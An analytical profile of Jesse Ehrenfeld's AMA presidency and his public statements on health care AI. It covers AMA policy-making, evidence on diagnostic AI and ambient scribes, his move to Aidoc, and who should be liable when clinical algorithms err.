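# Jesse Ehrenfeld's AMA presidency and his public advocacy on health care AI

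## Ehrenfeld, the AMA presidency and where he spoke about AI

Jesse M. Ehrenfeld is an American anesthesiologist and clinical informaticist (a physician who specializes in the information systems and data used in patient care). He was president of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, from June 2023 to June 2024. His term began a little over six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI) in interviews, columns and conference talks. He argued that AI should assist physicians rather than replace them, and that physicians should help design it. He also argued that liability for its errors should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, and that insurers should not deny care by algorithm. In 2026 he became chief medical officer of Aidoc, a medical AI company.

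An AMA president speaks for policy that other people vote on. Ehrenfeld's statements therefore need to be read alongside what the AMA had decided at the time, which was often less than a listener might have assumed.

### What an AMA president can do

The AMA includes more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. Delegates from these societies sit in its House of Delegates. The House meets every June and November and can adopt, amend or rescind policy at any meeting, according to the AMA's *Proceedings of the American Medical Association House of Delegates* (2024). A proposal usually arrives as a resolution from a delegation or a report from the Board of Trustees. A reference committee hears testimony and recommends adopting, amending or rejecting the proposal, or referring it for further study. The House then decides. The Texas delegation used this process in June 2024 for a resolution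 on AI, the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (2024).

The president serves for one year and has a small formal role in all this. Under the AMA's constitution, the House elects the president, who is one of the 21 members of the board in charge of the organization's property and finances. The board can also approve positions for the AMA's lobbying before the House has voted on them, as it did with AI in 2023.

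AMA presidents tend to take up an existing agenda. The AMA (2014) announced that Robert Wah, its president that year, would spend his tenure advancing the association's three strategic areas. Ehrenfeld took up the Recovery Plan for America's Physicians, a campaign on Medicare payment, burnout and related grievances. Morse, in *AMA agrees to develop principles on the benefits and consequences*, named it as the focus of Ehrenfeld's year. In his last speech as president, Ehrenfeld described the job as sharing a vision "as dictated by the policies of this House."

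### His views before ChatGPT

Ehrenfeld is board-certified in clinical informatics and anesthesiology, has developed digital tools for clinical use, and has edited the *Journal of Medical Systems*, which publishes research on health information technology. While president, he was a professor and senior associate dean at the Medical College of Wisconsin and a consultant to a World Health Organization advisory group on digital health. He joined the AMA board in 2014 and chaired it from 2019 to 2020.

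Ehrenfeld was speaking for the AMA on AI by 2018, when the House adopted its first policy on the subject. In the AMA's announcement, Ehrenfeld, then a board member, said that combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could improve on what either does alone. The AMA also settled on using "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence" in its documents. Its trustees had explained the choice in a report that May, as Becker's Hospital Review noted in *Why AMA refers to 'augmented intelligence,' not 'artificial intelligence,' in new policy*.

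Ehrenfeld made his fullest early statement on AI as board chair, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, in a talk to several hundred physicians and medical society staff at the AMA State Advocacy Summit in Bonita Springs, Florida. Robeznieks reported the talk for the AMA's news service in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*. Ehrenfeld defended the term "augmented" because machines in health care work alongside physicians and under their guidance, and he said nothing can replace medicine's human component. He noted that genomics and the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians record and read patient data, had both raised questions about payment, regulation, liability and training. He concluded that such questions should be settled before asking physicians to fit a technology into their work.

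He also said that everyone sees it when a badly designed airplane crashes, but he worried that a poorly validated algorithm could spread bias through the health system and harm millions of people before anybody noticed.

These are recognizably the arguments he made as president, but ChatGPT changed the kind of AI they were about. The trustees later recalled that in 2018 physicians thought of AI mainly as medical devices and decision support. By 2023, delegates were worrying about chatbots that give medical advice.

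"Augmented intelligence" expresses a view of how physicians ought to use AI, and it describes some products poorly. At the same Florida meeting, Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist and company founder, presented IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in a primary care office. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to make the diagnosis on its own, with no specialist reviewing the result. AMA policy already required developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures, so the organization clearly knew that the term did not fit everything its policy covered, and the term's vagueness caused problems for the AMA in 2024.

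### Three speeches to the House

Ehrenfeld addressed the House of Delegates three times as president, and AI barely figures.

In his June 2023 inaugural address, *A More Inclusive and Equitable Future for Medicine* (2023), Ehrenfeld gave AI one sentence, saying that medicine was only beginning to see its promise and that it could transform the profession. Most of the speech concerned discrimination. He told delegates about his son, born ten weeks early, who needed a blood transfusion at a time when federal rules barred Ehrenfeld and his husband from donating because they are gay. He was the AMA's first openly gay president, and he described standing at the back of the same assembly as a medical student in 2001, doubting that it had a place for him. He came closest to his argument about AI when he said that human connection must stay at the center of an "increasingly digitized world." The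 trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, in *New AMA President Ehrenfeld Stresses Health Equity Mission* (2023), covered the speech as one about equity and put AI in a separate item about a vote of the AMA's House of Delegates.

Ehrenfeld did not mention AI in his November address, *Why It Has to Be Us* (2023). He began with physicians' exhaustion and suicides, then moved to Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, whose payments to physicians had by his figures fallen 26 percent since 2001 after inflation. He had the delegates take out their phones and email Congress from their seats. He also went through the pillars of the Recovery Plan, none of which is AI: Medicare reform, resistance to wider powers for nonphysicians, telehealth, prior authorization (an insurer's demand to approve a treatment before paying for it) and burnout. The omission is more striking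 because the board on which he sat approved a full set of AI principles on November 14, three days after he spoke.

In his June farewell speech, *Why We Fight* (2024), Ehrenfeld gave AI one line, saying the AMA was "defining the guardrails for safe and effective health AI." Medicare payment, which had by then declined 29 percent, remained the top advocacy priority. Earlier in the speech, though, he listed the burdens of office he would willingly take on again, including another conference keynote if it helped technology innovators understand what physicians need.

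### Where he did speak about AI

Ehrenfeld did most of his advocacy on AI at conferences and in the media. He spoke at AIMed, a conference on AI in medicine, in 2023, and at CES, the consumer technology trade show in Las Vegas, in January 2024. Over the year he also discussed AI with Politico and the trade press and on the AMA's own podcasts. When the AMA published its AI principles in late November 2023, the press release carried his statement.

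Ehrenfeld was scheduled to give the closing keynote, "Unlocking the Potential: AMA's Initiatives in Advancing AI in Medicine," on December 15, 2023, at the AI in Healthcare Forum in San Diego, run by HIMSS, a society for health information technology. In an interview beforehand, reported in Morse's *AMA: AI needs governance policies prior to adoption*, he said that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, could not substitute for effective regulation. He wanted governance policies in place before adoption, physicians involved from the start of development, and points at which a human intervenes in any clinical decision that AI influences. Much of this follows the AMA's published principles almost phrase for phrase. His complaint that so much earlier technology had been "a burden, rather than an asset" seems to draw more on his experience as a practicing anesthesiologist.

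Ehrenfeld also wrote a 2024 column for the AMA's website, *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*. In it, he explained the principles to physicians who had become skeptical after using bad record systems. The column lists him as immediate past president, so it may date from the weeks just after his term.

AI was a central theme of what Ehrenfeld said as president to technologists, reporters and readers outside the AMA's meetings, but he did not present it as a priority to the delegates who elected him. Other trustees also spoke for the AMA on the subject. At the June 2023 meeting, Alexander Ding explained the vote on chatbots to the press, and Marilyn Heine spoke about insurers' use of AI. Ehrenfeld's training in informatics probably made him the natural choice for technology conferences. A president with a different specialty might have given the same floor speeches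 but far fewer keynotes.

### The policy he spoke from

When Ehrenfeld took office, the AMA had a foundational AI policy from 2018 and another from 2019 on coverage and payment. The House added to them that same week by directing the AMA to study large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and to report back in June 2024 with recommendations and proposed regulations. The directive's title, "Assessing the Potentially Dangerous Intersection Between AI and Misinformation," suggests that delegates were wary. They also called for closer oversight of insurers that use AI to review claims.

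The board did not wait for the year to run out. It approved a set of principles from the AMA's Council on Legislation and released them on November 28, two weeks later, as Citeline reported in *AMA Establishes Principles For 'Augmented Intelligence'*. In announcing them the AMA called for:

- oversight across the whole of government, with a role for hospitals and professional bodies;
- disclosure by developers of how they designed and trained a tool, under legal mandate where possible;
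- disclosure and documentation when AI directly affects a patient's care, access to care or medical record;
- policies on generative AI within each health care organization before anyone there uses it;
- protection of privacy and security, and active efforts to find and reduce bias;
- limits on physicians' liability;
- human review, audits and stronger regulation where payers automate coverage decisions.

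Throughout the principles, oversight is based on risk. A tool should receive scrutiny and validation in proportion to the harm it could do, so software for booking appointments would face less of both than software that proposes a diagnosis.

The AMA's board had approved these positions for lobbying, but its House of Delegates had not. According to one AMA member, California bill AB 3030's author reported drawing on them. The bill would require a warning label on AI-written messages to patients, even if a physician had checked the text.

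In June 2024, the trustees used the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) to ask the House of Delegates to turn the principles into policy. They proposed binding national rules, arguing that voluntary compliance "is not sufficient," and wanted physicians to apply their judgment earlier in the care plan when the possible harm was greater. Delegates mostly applauded the aims but, MDedge reported, could not agree on the text and postponed the matter until November.

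Much of the dispute was about disclosure. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician and informaticist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, asked how many people in the room could tell when their own EHR was running an algorithm. Physicians who do not know can hardly inform their patients, and Libby wanted the companies that make and sell the software to be responsible for disclosure. The AMA's Integrated Physician Practice Section (2024) had prepared a longer critique with 17 physician executives. They pointed out that physicians do not document every tool used in every procedure, and that a doctor who orders a blood test explains its purpose without reciting its sensitivity and specificity. They suggested detailed disclosure for AI in clinical decisions and a general notice, like a privacy form, for AI in scheduling or record retrieval. They also complained that the board's paper lacked a clear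 framework for "augmented intelligence," although an AMA advisory group already distinguished assistive, augmentative and autonomous AI. Without such a framework, it was hard to say whether a simple if-then alert counted as augmented intelligence.

These are good objections from people who run such systems. A duty to disclose everything would have created a lot of paperwork, and patients would have learned little from it.

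Steven Kroft, editor of the *American Journal of Clinical Pathology*, separately complained about an omission, saying that language models had made fake papers easier to write and harder to catch, and that such papers end up in the evidence physicians rely on. The reference committee heard all this along with the Texas resolution, which would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term in health care, and another resolution on insurers. In the AMA's *Report of Reference Committee B* (2024), the committee recommended sending all the items back, and the House did so.

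The trustees returned in November 2024 with a version that met many of the objections. In the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, they tied disclosure to risk and confined it mainly to AI that affects medical decisions at the point of care. They also distinguished disclosure from informed consent, which some delegates had feared it would become. In a new section on misinformation, they asked journals to refuse AI systems as authors and to require authors to disclose their use of AI. In the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2024), the reference committee also proposed that the human who checks an AI's clinical output be a licensed physician able to provide the same service without the AI.

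The House adopted the report as amended, according to the AMA's *Reports of the Board of Trustees* (2024), but held back one item for a separate decision, a ban on putting confidential or proprietary information into prompts. Ehrenfeld had left the presidency five months earlier. The guardrails he mentioned in his farewell were still a draft at the time. During the first five months of his term, he could cite the House's earlier AI policies. From November 2023, the broadest AI document he could cite did not yet have the delegates' approval.

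## What AI should do in medicine, and the physician's part in designing it

While delegates debated the wording of AMA policy, Ehrenfeld made broader claims about AI in interviews and talks. He said that AI cannot diagnose or treat disease and should take over paperwork first. He also said that it will never replace physicians, but that physicians who use it will replace those who do not. He wanted physicians involved in designing it from the start. His claim about diagnosis has held up least well.

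### Diagnosis and treatment

In a 2023 AMA interview, *ChatGPT, AI in health care and the future of medicine*, Ehrenfeld said that even the most advanced algorithms "still can't diagnose and treat diseases" and that trying to make them do so was the wrong approach. He wanted AI to be a copilot, not an autopilot. ChatGPT had reportedly passed the US medical licensing exam, but Ehrenfeld, who writes questions for the exam, said it is full of textbook cases and patients rarely follow the textbook. They bring complicated social and psychiatric histories, and two people having similar surgery may want different things from it. He thought an algorithm would give both the same generic answer even if it could analyze their histories and preferences. He also distrusted the data, since most large medical datasets held little beyond basic demographics and diagnosis codes.

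Much of this repeats, nearly word for word, an editorial on ChatGPT that he co-wrote for the *Journal of Medical Systems* that March. He told the trade magazine TechNation that he wrote it because people misunderstood language models and some expected them to replace physicians. He conceded in the editorial, but not in the interview, that algorithms may one day learn to read CT scans and identify skin lesions on their own, so his objection was partly that they could not do so yet.

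The claim was too broad even in 2023. That July he told Politico about a promising AI tool that scans for diabetic retinopathy and could be used in primary care offices or pharmacies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Physicians who use AI will replace those who don’t,’ AMA chief says*. The FDA had already cleared IDx-DR to make that diagnosis without a specialist. Becker's paraphrases Ehrenfeld as saying that AI would not take over the diagnosis and treatment of *most* diseases, which is easier to defend. In 2023 he had good reason to doubt that any system could diagnose an ordinary patient with an unexplained complaint.

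Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) have since tested that on real cases. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, they gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two attending physicians worked from the same cases, and two others scored all the diagnoses without knowing their source. At triage, when the record contains the least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8 percent of cases, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 percent for the physicians. By admission, the gap between o1 and the better physician had narrowed to 79.7 versus 75.9 percent. These were second opinions based on written records, though, and much of emergency medicine consists of deciding who needs what immediately.

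Google's AMIE, a conversational system, has since questioned patients directly. In a Boston clinic, 100 adults described their symptoms to it by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched and could step in. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that the supervisors never had to stop a chat. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90 percent of cases. Blinded evaluators rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the primary care providers, and their ratings of the treatment plans showed no significant difference in safety or appropriateness. The providers' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

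That comparison is flawed because the providers received AMIE's list before the visit, which may have influenced their diagnoses and even the final diagnosis in the chart. The providers could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not. The researchers left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. They also had no control group, so they could not tell whether anyone's health improved.

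Still, Ehrenfeld's contrast between exam questions and real patients is much less convincing now when the task is to list likely diagnoses. His point about patients' differing goals has held up better. A plan can be medically sound and still not suit the person who has to follow it, and the human providers still did better on practicality.

The largest trial supports using AI as a copilot for physicians. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

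Utah has let AI go further in treatment than Ehrenfeld thought possible, though within very narrow limits. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From the 101st to the 500th, a physician reviews decisions after the AI has prescribed, and after that checks a weekly sample. The pilot is evidence of what a state will permit, but there is little evidence yet of how well the AI prescribes.

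### Paperwork first

Ehrenfeld cited burnout as the reason to start with paperwork. In the AMA interview, he said that half of physicians reported being burned out and that a fifth planned to leave medicine within two years. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2024, he said physicians spend two hours on paperwork in the EHR for every hour with patients (AMA, *AI, health care and the strange future of medicine*, 2024). In the editorial, he and his co-author had wanted fewer clicks and no pop-up warnings. They had imagined software that fills in orders and billing codes as the physician writes a note, and that condenses a long chart into a history the patient can quickly confirm.

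He also disclosed at South by Southwest that he sat on an advisory council for Augmedix, a publicly traded company that sells virtual scribes. As AMA president, he was urging hospitals to start with documentation while advising a company that would profit if they did. That is a reason to look for evidence from other people, and a fair amount now exists.

Most of it concerns ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis published in August 2026, covers 13 studies of them, including two randomized trials. In one of the trials, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. On a scale from 0 to 400, task load fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other. Work exhaustion also fell.

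The evidence that scribes save time is weaker. The pooled estimate is a saving, but its confidence interval runs from a large saving to a moderate loss. The reviewers also judged the evidence on burnout limited, partly because two commercial products dominate the research and because a new clinic could plausibly see no benefit.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no randomized comparison group, and novelty could explain some of the change over such a short period. In the simulated primary care visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), documentation fell from 36.3 to 11.2 percent of the encounter, but the visits did not become significantly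 shorter.

Ehrenfeld was largely right that AI could make paperwork less draining. It is still unclear whether it saves physicians much time. But he cared most about returning their attention to the patient, and a visit of the same length with less typing would meet that standard.

### Replacement, and who is using AI

Three years is too short a time to test Ehrenfeld's claim that AI will "never" replace physicians. In interviews, he defended it by describing what he does for patients, such as putting a hand on someone's shoulder before surgery. He also pointed out that the country has too few physicians. But AI can take over part of a job without taking over all of it. Interim results from the Swedish trial showed a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload, as the news service ecancer noted in January 2026. That cut is welcome during a shortage, but a hospital with enough radiologists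 might decide to employ fewer of them.

The other half of his slogan, that physicians who use AI will replace those who do not, assumes that AI makes its users better, which is not always true. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases, the median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4, 74 for physicians without it and 92 for GPT-4 alone. On five cases about managing treatment, the medians were 41, 34 and 42 percent. These are small sets of cases and an old model, but using GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' diagnostic scores, even though the model scored much higher alone. In the mammography trial, where AI was part of an organized screening process, physicians and AI together did much better. How a hospital builds AI into the work probably matters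 more than whether a given physician uses it.

The AMA's surveys show how quickly use has spread. At CES in January 2024, Ehrenfeld presented the first of them, of 1,081 physicians. Nearly two-thirds saw advantages in AI, and 41 percent were equally excited and concerned, according to O'Reilly, in *What’s needed to build physician trust in health care AI*. The AMA has repeated the survey twice:

| Survey dates | Respondents | AMA's headline figure for use | Named at least one use | Unsure what their practice offered |
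|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1,081 | 38% | 38% | not an option |
| November 2024 | 1,183 | 66% | 48% | 18% |
| January–February 2026 | 1,692 | 81% | 72% | 9% |

The headline figures for 2024 and 2026 include physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA gave the breakdown in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), but in the press release Morse compared 81 percent directly with 38 percent as the share of physicians who use AI. Without the unsure physicians, the rise from 38 to 72 percent is still impressive, though it is approximate because the AMA lengthened the list of uses and began counting partly completed questionnaires.

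Ehrenfeld (2025) made a similar slip in his May column, *Prioritizing humanity in our AI future*, when he wrote that AI use had nearly doubled "from 2024 to 2025." The surveys behind the claim date from August 2023 and November 2024. He may have been thinking of February 2025, when the AMA published the second survey as *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care*. The doubling also depends on the 66 percent figure, since the share of physicians who could name a use had risen by only about a quarter.

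Physicians have mostly taken up AI in the order Ehrenfeld recommended. The exception is summarizing medical research and standards of care, which was the most common use in 2026, at 39 percent, ahead of documentation tools. Assistive diagnosis had reached 17 percent, up from 12 percent in 2024. The survey does not show whether physicians who avoid AI are losing work to those who use it. But 70 percent of respondents were seriously concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, a worry the slogan does not address.

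By the time of the column, Ehrenfeld had also changed his position on diagnosis, writing that AI could detect disease "earlier than humanly possible." He now worried that patients would come to see physicians as interpreters of an algorithm's output, and he argued that human judgment must take over where data are scarce. This argument is better than the one from 2023 because it can still hold as the software improves, but it also leaves physicians a smaller role that only they can fill.

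### Physicians in the design

Ehrenfeld based his argument about design on electronic health records (EHRs). At the 2023 AIMed summit, he called them "a cautionary tale" because federal money had pushed a clumsy national rollout of systems that developers had built for good reasons but mostly without physicians (Taschetta-Millane, 2023). At South by Southwest, he described a patient who mentioned, as he was leaving her room, that she had gone into cardiac arrest in recovery after her last operation. He had read her chart, but the arrest was recorded in a small nursing note where he would never have thought to look.

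The example illustrates bad design, but it doesn't show that consulting physicians would have prevented it. Two of his fellow panelists had more direct experience of building tools. Claire Novorol, a physician who co-founded the symptom-checking company Ada Health, said her team first built a diagnostic aid for doctors. When they tried it in clinics, the doctors had no time to enter everything twice, so the company rebuilt it as a questionnaire that patients complete before the visit. Testing with physicians exposed a flaw that the designers, some of them physicians, had missed.

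Mark Sendak, a data scientist with medical training at Duke, said developers treat it as dogma that a tool must fit the way clinicians already work. Some of the most successful projects at Duke had instead changed how clinicians worked. The hospital reorganized its emergency response team to visit patients whom an algorithm had flagged as high-risk, before anyone called for help. Developers might never have proposed this if they had asked clinicians only what would suit their existing routine.

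At AIMed, Ehrenfeld said physicians need answers to four questions about a digital tool: whether it works, whether insurance will cover it, who is accountable if something goes wrong, and whether it works in their own practice. The last question is separate from the first because a model that performs well on one hospital's data can fail on another hospital's patients. Physicians on a design team can help with both of those questions, but they can do little about coverage, which payers decide, or accountability, which depends on law and contracts.

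A physician's presence also does not remove bias from training data. At AIMed and CES, Ehrenfeld repeated his earlier warning about unnoticed bias, with racial bias as his main example. He wanted developers to include diverse patients in their datasets and to test for bias in diverse communities. That requires data on each group and people to analyze it. Sendak said that a national partnership of health organizations had spent six to eight months on the problem and produced 37 procedures, including monitoring tools after they are in use.

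Ehrenfeld's most concrete work on design was in technical standards. He co-chaired the AI committee of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices. With the British standards body BSI, AAMI published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO 14971 is the standard for managing risk in all kinds of medical devices, though Taschetta-Millane quotes Ehrenfeld calling it a standard about AI. A manufacturer that follows it identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, reduces the risks and keeps monitoring them once the product is on sale.

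An earlier white paper from the two bodies had explained why this process is harder to apply to AI. A system may keep learning after its release, it may change its output without a clinician's oversight, and even a well-trained clinician may not understand how it reached an answer. Assessing such a product once is therefore not enough. Ehrenfeld said the FDA had recognized the new guidance for use with medical devices. This gave physicians a way to bring their concerns into engineering practice, at least for AI that counts as a device.

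An obvious objection is that the AMA represents physicians and gains from keeping them in charge. The editorial gives this some support, because Ehrenfeld and his co-author worried that administrators would threaten to replace physicians who resist an algorithm with nonphysician clinicians who would obediently follow it. The Recovery Plan likewise opposed wider powers for nonphysicians. Other AMA leaders shared Ehrenfeld's position on the physician's role. Robeznieks reported in *Tomorrow’s health tech must avoid the EHR’s mistakes. Here’s how* that James Madara, then the AMA's chief executive, made the same argument, using the EHR as his example. In December 2025, his successor, John Whyte, was still calling for physicians to take a central role, according to Lubell (2025) in *AMA CEO*.

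The objection does not refute the argument, because clinicians know things about their work that engineers need to learn, as Novorol's company found, and Ehrenfeld's enthusiasm for eye screening in pharmacies did little to protect specialists' territory. But engineers also need to learn from patients and from nurses, who write the notes that physicians fail to find. The case for involving people who know the work therefore does not establish that physicians should lead.

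Physicians seem to care more about proof than about whether physicians helped develop a tool. The AMA's 2026 survey asked a subset of respondents to choose the two kinds of evidence they look for in an AI tool. Half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40 percent chose US clinical trials, while 24 percent chose openness about physicians' involvement in development. Still, 85 percent hoped to be consulted on what their own practice adopts or put in charge of the decision. But the share reporting no influence over technology decisions rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2024.

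### Aidoc

On January 7, 2026, Aidoc announced that Ehrenfeld had joined as chief medical officer. The company said he had "recently concluded" his term at the AMA, though it had ended about 19 months earlier. Stempniak reports in *Radiology vendor Aidoc hires former AMA president as chief medical officer* that Ehrenfeld also remained a part-time professor at the Medical College of Wisconsin.

Aidoc's software analyzes scans as they come in and moves a patient up the radiologist's list if it suspects a brain hemorrhage or a clot in the lung. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, said in KFF's *When Minutes Matter, What Is AI's Role?* (2026) that the company does not aim to replace physicians. This is the copilot Ehrenfeld had asked for, but it raises the problem of excess warnings he had complained about in the editorial. Walach said that if an algorithm wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy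 scans and a hospital runs 20 such algorithms, the hospital should expect about one false alarm per scan. He said Aidoc's newer model correctly clears up to 99.7 percent of scans that lack a given disease. With 20 diseases, that would mean a false alarm on roughly one scan in 17.

Walach also wants hospital leaders to choose a single AI strategy for the whole organization, which he admitted "may be less democratic" than letting each department pick its own tools. Aidoc has hired Ehrenfeld to help health systems make that change. In 2023, Ehrenfeld and his co-author wanted useful AI to come from the bottom up and warned against administrators who demand that clinicians obey it. An organization-wide system doesn't have to require such obedience, but it gives individual physicians less choice.

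Since January, Ehrenfeld has spoken mostly about deploying AI widely. On the day of the announcement, he joined a CES panel on AI agents that covered agents that make clinical decisions, among other topics. On March 9 he gave the opening keynote at a physicians' forum during the HIMSS conference, which HIMSS's *From Hype to Healing* (2026) described as a look at real-world uses of AI. He told HIMSS TV that he had presented case studies and lessons from scaling AI across 1,700 hospitals in 19 countries. His employer, Aidoc, had said two months earlier that it served more than 1,600 hospitals, so the lessons presumably came from its work.

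None of this shows that he shaped his AMA advocacy to suit a future employer. He had favored AI that assists physicians since at least 2018, and he did not name Aidoc when he disclosed his company ties at South by Southwest. He had also argued for placing more liability on developers, a position that someone hoping to work for one would have had reason to avoid. But he now has a direct interest in hospitals buying clinical AI, so his accounts of how well it works deserve the same scrutiny as any vendor's.

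His employer, Aidoc, is also moving into the work he once said AI could not do. In June 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to an Aidoc product that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to Reuter's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026). Breakthrough status speeds up review but is not clearance. In August, twelve US health systems joined Aidoc in a consortium on diagnostic AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). The members said they would share what they learn about evidence and governance with the rest of medicine.

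## Oversight, transparency and liability for errors

Ehrenfeld wanted physicians to help design AI but not to bear all the liability for its errors. He argued that developers and hospitals are usually better able to prevent those errors. He also said physicians cannot judge a tool without information that its makers rarely gave them, so he supported a federal rule requiring disclosure. The government will withdraw that requirement on December 28, 2026.

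### Who can best prevent the harm

In the 2023 AMA interview, the host asked who would be liable when AI eventually made a mistake. Ehrenfeld answered that liability should fall on the people "best positioned to mitigate the harm." He thought this would probably be the developer or the organization that buys and installs the tool, and often not the clinician who relies on its output. He said that if clinicians were held liable anyway, they would struggle to justify using AI, which would "kill the market."

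Ehrenfeld starts from Guido Calabresi's law and economics argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accidents cost society less when the law holds liable whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost. The developer of an AI tool chooses the training data and can test the tool before selling it. A hospital can try it on its own patients and switch it off, but a physician in the middle of a clinic can't do any of these things.

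But the same principle would sometimes place liability on the physician. If software reports that a visibly worsening patient is fine, the physician at the bedside may be the only one who can catch the error in time. Ehrenfeld's position allowed for this, since he objected to placing liability *solely* on the end user and told TechNation that someone else could better reduce the risk "in many cases."

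His prediction about the market is harder to defend. In the AMA's surveys, physicians' use of AI grew quickly after 2023. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that health care providers in most states were still liable when something went wrong with an AI tool. The growth doesn't fully test his prediction, because physicians mostly started with tasks such as paperwork, where a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason they have been slower to use AI for diagnosis.

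Ehrenfeld also told TechNation that many companies shared his view. Vendors might like to pass all the liability to their customers, but they gain nothing if those customers then refuse to buy.

### The hospital's algorithm

In June 2023 Ehrenfeld described to Healthcare Dive a hypothetical case in which a large health system buys an algorithm from another company and builds it into its EHR. A physician relies on the tool and "may not even know that it's there." Ehrenfeld thought it would be wrong to hold that physician responsible if the tool failed.

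Suppose the algorithm scores patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wrongly rates one as low-risk. The physician sees no warning and sends the patient home, where he dies. His family could sue the physician, the hospital or the developer. Each claim would depend on different facts, and the details vary by state.

To win a negligence claim against the physician, the family would have to prove that the physician fell short of what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the death. The algorithm's error does not prove negligence. If the patient had a high fever and falling blood pressure, a competent physician would have acted without any alert, so the hidden software would not excuse a failure to act. If the signs were faint and most colleagues would have trusted the same screen, the physician should win.

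So the law does not automatically blame the physician, even in Ehrenfeld's example, but a successful defense can still take years. In March 2024, Politico's *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* described earlier cases in which doctors gave poor care because an intake form was incomplete or the medical literature was wrong. Courts rarely excused those doctors, and they also let suits proceed against doctors who had followed allegedly faulty software.

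A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of physicians it employs, but a claim on that basis fails if the physician did nothing wrong. The family would have a stronger claim that the hospital itself was negligent, perhaps because it never tested the algorithm on its own patients or never told its staff that the algorithm was in use. This claim fits Ehrenfeld's example best, since the hospital chose the tool and did not disclose it.

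The family could argue that the developer's product had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings. This is the hardest claim to win. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and proving that a safer design was possible usually requires access to the model and expensive experts. Contracts can also block the claim. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reported that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

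Federal law can also protect the developer. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who has studied court cases on software errors, told Politico that a doctrine called preemption bars some lawsuits over devices the FDA regulates. A company that insists its product is not a medical device gives up that protection. But the Supreme Court has mostly limited preemption to devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. Most AI devices reach the market by a shorter route, based on their similarity to a product already on sale.

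Mello expects courts will have to adapt their doctrines to give patients a remedy against developers. Until then, she said, "Physicians are the ones that kind of get left holding the bag." Her account supports Ehrenfeld's complaint as a description of what tends to happen, though not of what the law requires.

### The federal proposal

In the AMA interview, Ehrenfeld said a current federal proposal would hold physicians "solely liable" for harm from an algorithm they relied on. He did not name the proposal, but his later column indicates that he meant a rule the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had proposed in August 2022 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 forbids discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. According to the National Law Review, HHS had become concerned about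 bias in AI during the pandemic, when states used AI in their plans for rationing care.

The proposal barred hospitals, practices and insurers from discriminating through the clinical algorithms they used in making decisions. HHS explained that these organizations would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed, but could be liable for decisions they made in reliance on them. Ehrenfeld's wording echoes that explanation.

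Ehrenfeld overstated what the proposal meant. It was about discrimination, so a sepsis tool that failed equally for everyone would not have violated it. It did not change malpractice or product liability law, or single out physicians. A physician who owned a practice could have faced the duty directly, but in Ehrenfeld's example it would have fallen mainly on the hospital, the implementer he wanted to hold responsible. He was right about the developer, because a software company that takes no federal money would have had no duty under the rule.

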